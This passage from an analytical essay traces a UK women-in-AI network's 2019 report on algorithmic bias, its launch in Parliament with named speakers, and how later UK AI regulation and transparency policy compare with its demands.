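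Bo Cowgill and colleagues tested the claim about teams more directly in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020). They had about 400 AI engineers each write a program to predict people's maths scores, and varied the data, incentives and advice the engineers received. Most of the bias came from biased training data, and the researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code. However, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so combining predictions across groups improved accuracy.

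That is some support for mixed teams, though not for the usual reason. Women in the experiment were no better than men at avoiding bias, but members of a mixed group shared fewer blind spots. The experiment also used only one prediction task, and the engineers worked separately, so it offers little evidence about what happens when colleagues argue over a design.

The *Responsible AI White Paper* (2025), from AnitaB.org, an American organisation for women in computing, uses a broader idea of inclusion that involves the people a system affects as well as its developers. This seems right, because a team of well-paid graduates can be evenly split between men and women and still include nobody who has ever applied for a hardship grant.

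### The launch in Parliament

The network launched the report at the Houses of Parliament, most likely in the first half of 2019. Best Practice AI and AlgorithmWatch both date it to 2019, and Jobin and colleagues had included it in their survey by June of that year. The "2018 report" mentioned in the RegHorizon and Deloitte biographies is probably the same document, misdated.

Best Practice AI, a firm that sells AI advice to companies, describes a packed room and names seven speakers: Bartoletti, Joanna Bryson, Sue Daley of techUK, Reema Patel of the Ada Lovelace Institute, Roger Taylor of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Labour MP Jo Stevens, and Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who had chaired the Lords committee on AI. The firm summarises the evening by theme, so it gives most of the speeches only a sentence or two, and it omits Patel's.

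Bartoletti opened by saying that responsible AI means coming to terms with existing social inequalities. Bryson said that "data is computation done in advance", meaning that a dataset contains the results of people's past decisions, including discriminatory ones. In the hiring example, the managers had in effect already made the model's decisions. Taylor added that the people most affected by a decision often have little power over what counts as fair. This is a problem for the Certificate of Fairness, which would let industry define fairness.

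Stevens sat on the Commons committee for digital, culture, media and sport, which had been investigating Facebook and disinformation. She argued that big technology companies had run out of time to regulate themselves, given their recent failures to behave ethically. Only a year earlier, the Lords committee had advised waiting before introducing AI-specific regulation. The companies' failures weaken the case for waiting, though they do not prove that any particular law would work better.

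Daley was more cautious about the form regulation should take. She urged the network to consider building a regulator out of an existing institution, to avoid needless complexity and duplicated work. Her concern was fair, because a biased recruitment system could already interest both the data protection regulator and the equality regulator, and a third body might leave companies with three sets of guidance and complainants unsure whom to call. The report proposes a regulatory "function" alongside the Information Commissioner's Office, which leaves room for her suggestion because a function need not be a new organisation. The larger risk in using an existing body is that it might take on the extra duties without getting extra staff.

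Several people at the launch complained that critics too often treat regulation as a burden on business. Clement-Jones replied that it can create commercial opportunities. He has a point when buyers cannot judge quality. A hospital that cannot test diagnostic software may refuse to buy any until somebody it trusts has checked it, so a strict regulator helps honest sellers. That does not make all regulation good for business. Paperwork costs a start-up proportionally more than it costs Google, and the network's list would have created a lot of it.

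In a Lords debate on 12 February 2020, he said there was a big difference between what the government could do about its own use of algorithms and how it should regulate the private sector (Parallel Parliament, 2020). The report makes this distinction only in places. Ministers can change the government's own use of algorithms by instructing their departments, without waiting for a new law.

### The demands after 2019

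The government was not planning anything as strong as the network wanted. When asked about AI and equality law on 13 February 2019, the digital minister, Margot James, pointed to the new Centre's study of bias and to efforts to diversify the workforce, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) shows. Three weeks later, when asked about bias in public services, she cited the Data Ethics Framework, a set of principles for the public sector, according to Parallel Parliament. The department said it would wait for expert advice on liability for AI's mistakes.

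By 2020 Gardner was putting more emphasis on gentler measures. In *Don't write off algorithms*, written after a public outcry forced the government to abandon an algorithm for awarding school grades, she argued that AI was not good enough for high-risk decisions such as grades and visas. But she still saw plenty of good uses for it, such as National Grid's use of drones and AI to inspect 7,200 miles of power lines, and a Liverpool project that aimed to cut ambulance journey times by up to 40% by changing traffic lights.

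She sensibly suggested using AI more freely where it does not predict people's behaviour or make decisions about them. One of her examples does not clearly fit that description. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency was giving garages risk scores to find ones that might be testing vehicles badly, which had halved its enforcement visits. That is efficient, but the agency was using the scores to decide which businesses to inspect, and a garage owner with an unfairly bad score would want a way to challenge it.

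Gardner thought that new laws could help but were slow, vulnerable to lobbying and quickly outdated. She therefore promoted another of the network's ideas, an "AI Infomark" that would appear on any government website, app or document involving AI and link to an explanation of how the system works and what its risks are. Unlike the Certificate of Fairness, the mark would not certify the system. That makes it cheaper and harder to abuse, but it relies on citizens to read the explanation and complain. In a podcast for Response-ability.Tech, she similarly favoured small nudges and building on existing law.

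UK policy has since moved towards some of the demands and away from others, though there is no evidence linking these changes to the network. The government took the same position as Daley on the regulator. Its 2023 white paper on AI left the work to existing regulators and proposed neither a new regulator nor a licensing system like the one for medicines.

There has been more progress on notifying citizens. In 2024 the government required its departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools, including those that significantly influence decisions about the public. These records are useful to journalists and researchers, but a person who receives a refusal letter is less likely to look for them, which is the problem the Infomark was meant to solve.

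The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to make more kinds of significant decisions by machine alone, but they must tell the people affected, let them contest the decision and provide human review on request. These safeguards cover companies as well as public bodies, which is more than the network requested. They do not expressly require organisations to tell people what would have to change for them to get a different result.

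The government pledged £13.5 million for conversion degrees and funding for 1,000 scholarships for people from underrepresented groups, according to Nesta. Other women's organisations have continued to press ministers about bias. In July 2026, members of the National Council of Women GB (2026) presented evidence of AI's bias against women and girls at a round table hosted by the MP Jess Asato, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, came to meet the attendees.
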